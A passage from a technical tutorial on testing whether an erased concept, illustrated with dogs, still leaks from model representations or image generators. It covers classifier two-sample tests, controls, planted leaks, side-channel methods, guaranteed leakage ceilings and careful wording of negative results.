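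The dog test is an example of a classifier two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe it in five steps:

1. Label one set 0 and the other 1.
2. Mix them and split the result into training and test data.
3. Train a classifier on the training data.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test data.
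5. Compare that accuracy with what chance would give, which for n test examples is roughly a normal distribution with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n).

In one experiment, a small neural network had to distinguish research papers on different subjects, using 138 to 394 test examples. It detected the difference essentially every time. When both sets of papers came from the same subject, it reported a difference in only 0.2% of trials. A few hundred examples can therefore be enough to detect a large difference, but not the faint trace that an erasure method may leave.

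### Controls and planted leaks

As a positive control, the engineers run the same attackers on the same layer of the unedited model. If the attackers can't detect dogs there, their failure on the edited model isn't evidence that the edit worked.

They also need negative controls. One is to give random labels to scenes without dogs and run the whole test again. A score well above chance would mean that some of the same scenes are in both the training and test data. This control doesn't catch every fault. If the dog photographs came from one website and the others from another, the attackers may have learned to tell the websites apart. To check, the engineers take dog-free photographs from both websites and see whether the attackers can tell which website each came from.

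A positive control shows that the test can find a large leak. To learn the smallest leak it can find, the engineers create leaks of known size. They take vectors from dog-free photographs, label half of them "1" and half "0" at random, and add one of two faint patterns to each vector. The pattern matches the label with probability q, and nothing else in the vector depends on the label. If the pattern is always readable, the best possible attacker is right with probability q, and the leak is 1 − h(q) bits, where h is entropy as before. For q = 60%, this is 0.029 bits.

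The engineers plant leaks with several values of q, 20 times each, and run the complete test on each leak, including training and tuning. Suppose the test detects the leak in 16 of 20 trials at q = 54%. With 4,000 test images, even a perfect attacker would need q to be about 52% to detect the leak 80% of the time, so the gap between 52% and 54% comes from attackers that failed to learn the pattern well. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate, since 16 successes are compatible with a true detection rate from 56% to 94%.

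A test's sensitivity can differ greatly from one kind of leak to another. The engineers might find that the same test needs q = 65% to detect a planted signal that is the exclusive-or of two entries. They should plant several kinds of leak and report a limit for each. Gupta and colleagues describe detectors that learn from systems with known leaks, and note that such detectors don't transfer easily to unknown kinds. A sensitivity check has the same weakness, because the attackers may be unable to learn a kind of leak that nobody thought to plant.

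### Methods from security

Security researchers have long had to estimate what a system reveals about its secrets. In quantitative information flow, one common measure is the Bayes risk, another name for the Bayes error. The simplest way to estimate it is to run the system many times and count how often each secret occurs with each output. This fails when there are too many possible outputs, because most of them will appear once or never.

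Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, added nearest-neighbour classifiers, which can make sensible guesses about outputs missing from the training data. They compared the methods on artificial systems with known Bayes risk. In a system with 10,000 possible outputs, where similar outputs tended to come from the same secret, nearest neighbours needed 333 examples for an accurate estimate and counting needed 35,016. In another system, built to mislead nearest neighbours, they needed 29,863 examples and counting needed 22,908.

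Cherubin and colleagues assume that the system doesn't change during the test. Since no estimator's accuracy is guaranteed for a given number of examples, they recommend running several and using the one that converges fastest. On real data, however, a tester can see only that an estimate has stopped changing, which could happen before it converges, as with the trillion arbitrary codes described earlier.

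Gupta and colleagues search automatically over many kinds of classifier and treat the best one as an approximation to the Bayes-optimal classifier. They estimate the mutual information as the difference between that classifier's log loss and the log loss of a constant guess. They tested the method on secure web servers and found it more effective than existing detectors. As with any estimate from trained classifiers, the true value may be higher.

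Side-channel testing checks whether a device accidentally reveals secrets through signals such as its power consumption. The standard procedure, Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), records the signal while the device processes one fixed input many times, and again while it processes random inputs. It then uses a t-test at each moment of the recording to check whether the two averages differ. *Rosita* (2019) points out that a pass doesn't mean the device is secure, and that a failure gives little information about whether an attacker could exploit the leak. *Rosita++* (2021) adds that a pass applies only to the fixed inputs and the number of recordings used in the test.

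*Rosita++* also warns that the usual threshold, a t-value of 4.5, is suitable for a single test but not for many. Chance produces a value that extreme about seven times in a million. If each of 100,000 independent moments in a recording is tested, nearly half of all devices with no leak would fail.

According to *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), TVLA can't measure how vulnerable a device is or reliably detect leaks in devices that use masking. Masking splits a secret into random parts, for example two bits whose exclusive-or is the secret, so TVLA's comparison of averages at single moments finds nothing. *Beyond TVLA* (2026), which is about the hardware that runs neural networks, describes an alternative that trains a neural network to distinguish the two groups of recordings. This classifier two-sample test can in principle learn combinations such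 as the exclusive-or.

### Guaranteed ceilings

All the tests so far give a lower bound on leakage. The only way to get an upper bound is to restrict the representation so that you can compute the best possible attacker, or at least bound its performance.

The simplest restriction is to allow only a few codes. Suppose an encoder puts every photograph into one of three cells and passes on only the cell's name. The engineers fix the encoder and then count how many of 2,000 new photographs fall into each cell.

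| Cell | With a dog | Without a dog | Best guess | Right guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 400 | Dog | 500 |
| B | 300 | 300 | Either | 300 |
| C | 200 | 300 | No dog | 300 |

The best guesses are right for 1,100 of the 2,000 photographs, or 55%. Even an enormous neural network can only use a cell's name to choose a guess, and there are only 2³ = 8 ways to assign guesses to the three cells. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a measured average is likely to fall below the true one. Applying it to all eight assignments at once adds 3.6 percentage points to the 55%. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that no attacker would be right more than 58.6% of the time on photographs from the same source, which limits the leakage to 0.17 bits.

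However, three cells can hold very little information about a picture. With 1,000 cells, the encoder could pass on more, but there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible assignments, and the same calculation on 2,000 photographs would add 42 points instead of 3.6.

In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to tables of personal data. A decision tree sorts the records into cells, and a statistical procedure puts a confidence limit on each cell and then on the total. They measure leakage by how much the rate of positive predictions can differ between two groups. In one test on health records, a classifier trained on the cells had positive prediction rates that differed by 26.2 points between age groups. The guaranteed maximum for any classifier was 39.1 points, so no attacker could identify the age group with more than 69.6% balanced accuracy. They trained 24 other classifiers,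 half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below the maximum.

FARE's best accuracy was within 1.5 points of what unprotected data allowed. But when the researchers reused its representations for new tasks, it sometimes lost more accuracy than other methods, and the guaranteed maximum was as high as 73 points.

Balunović and colleagues restrict the encoder instead of the number of codes. They use normalizing flows, which are invertible networks with an exact formula for how they change probability densities. If the distribution of the original data is known for both groups, the formula gives the density of any code in each group. The best attacker picks the group with the higher density, and its accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the statistical distance between the two groups' codes.

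On the census records, the calculated ceiling on attacker accuracy was 61.12%, and a newly trained attacker reached 59.56%. Accuracy on the main task was 84.43%, compared with about 86% for three adversarial methods. Task accuracy fell much more on the crime data, from 85% to 69%, when the ceiling was lowered from 100% to 61.5%.

This ceiling is reliable only if the estimated distribution of the data is accurate. If the estimate for each group is off by at most ε/2, the true Δ is at most ε higher than the calculated one, but testers usually can't work out ε. Balunović and colleagues warn that the effects of poor estimates are largely unexplored, particularly for high-dimensional data. Their method also uses a different encoder for each group, so testers would have to know whether a photograph contains a dog before encoding it.

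Luo and colleagues let the user choose both the permitted difference between groups and the confidence level. They report that FARE's guarantees were often several times looser than the limit a user wanted. Their own method stayed within the limit in at least 90% of trials and often kept more accuracy. But their proof assumes, as they acknowledge, that the test uses the best possible attacker. In practice they train a neural network to approximate that attacker, so the guarantee could fail if a different attacker did better.

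Adding noise is another way to get a ceiling on leakage. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) adds enough noise to keep the mutual information between private data and what a system releases below a set limit. The limit applies to every attack, but it depends on an assumed distribution for the private data. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) extends the method to models that generate their output one step at a time, where the noise must account for what an attacker has learned from earlier steps.

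Both papers protect private data, but hiding a visual concept this way could destroy much of the other information in the latent code. Limiting the total information in a code of 2,048 numbers to less than 0.1 bits would require Gaussian noise with a standard deviation about 120 times that of the numbers themselves, and a decoder could rebuild nothing from the result. Adding noise only to the dog information would do less damage, but the engineers would have to know where in the code that information is.

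### Ceilings for image generators

None of these methods yet works for a large image generator. A handful of cells can't produce a useful picture, and nobody can estimate the distribution of natural photographs accurately enough for normalizing flows to give a trustworthy ceiling. Mansi and colleagues put a ceiling on a different quantity, the probability that an edited generator draws the concept when the text vector it receives is close to those of prompts for the concept.

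They move the vectors of several hundred prompts in a direction that a linear probe associates with the concept. One classifier checks that each new vector still encodes the concept, and another checks whether the resulting picture shows it. Their upper bound is the sum of four terms. For violent content in an unedited generator, at 99% confidence, these were:

- vectors that failed the first check, counted as if they always produced the concept: 26.8%
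- pictures in which the second classifier detected violence: 15.8%
- the two classifiers' measured error rates: 27.1%
- allowances for sampling error: 4.0%

The total is 73.7%, but the classifier detected violence in only 15.8% of the pictures. For edited models, Mansi and colleagues treat the gap between their bound and the success rate of attacks as leakage that the attacks missed. Some of the gap may be missed leakage, but a bound built this way would exceed the true rate even if the attacks had found all the leakage.

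The bound also applies to an average over the chosen vectors. A model could satisfy a bound of 5% and still draw the concept every time for a few vectors, which are the ones an attacker looks for. In 4 of 36 comparisons, an attack's success rate exceeded the bound. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that the bound doesn't limit what an attacker can achieve.

Two of the assumptions are also doubtful. The calculation treats 138,156 vectors as independent, although they come from only 600 prompts. If vectors from the same prompt behave alike, the allowance of 0.5 points for the first check is too small. The same formula gives 7.6 points for 600 independent samples. The calculation also assumes that the classifiers' error rates hold for the edited model's pictures, but Wei and colleagues found detectors far less accurate on such pictures than on an unedited model's.

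### Wording a negative result

A report of a negative result should state the test, the attacker's access and the uncertainty. When the result depends on a detector, the report should also give the share of real cases the detector finds. For example, suppose people have checked the detector on this model's pictures and it finds 70% of the dogs they see. The earlier limit of 0.6% for zero detections in 500 pictures then rises to 0.6% divided by 0.7, or about 0.9%.

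Shi and colleagues write that each of their negative results is "specific to the tested direction and dose". The wordings below are limited in the same way and use hypothetical results for the dog example. None of these results would justify the sentence "The model no longer contains the concept 'dog'."

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| One detector and one prompt | "We generated 500 pictures from the prompt 'an image of a dog'. Our detector, which finds 70% of the dogs that people see in this model's pictures, found none. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.9% of pictures from this prompt contain a dog." |
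| Five kinds of attacker on one layer | "We trained five kinds of attacker on 12,000 vectors from this layer. The one that did best in tuning was right for 50.3% of 4,000 new photographs (95% interval: 48.8% to 51.8%). A different attacker might do better." |
| The same attackers, with controls and planted leaks | "The same attackers detected dogs easily in the unedited model. They also found a planted leak in 16 of 20 trials when the best possible accuracy was 54%. When the leak was an exclusive-or of two entries, they needed 65%. We don't know how well they detect other kinds." |
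| A search for inputs that bring dogs back | "We searched for a text vector that makes the edited model draw a dog, using 100 example pictures and 3,000 steps. It drew one in 2 of 100 attempts, and the unedited model did so in 75 of 100. We did not try other searches or retrain the model." |
| Three cells and a calculated ceiling | "With 95% confidence, no attacker who sees only the cell can tell whether a photograph contains a dog more than 58.6% of the time. This applies to photographs from the same source, half of them with dogs." |
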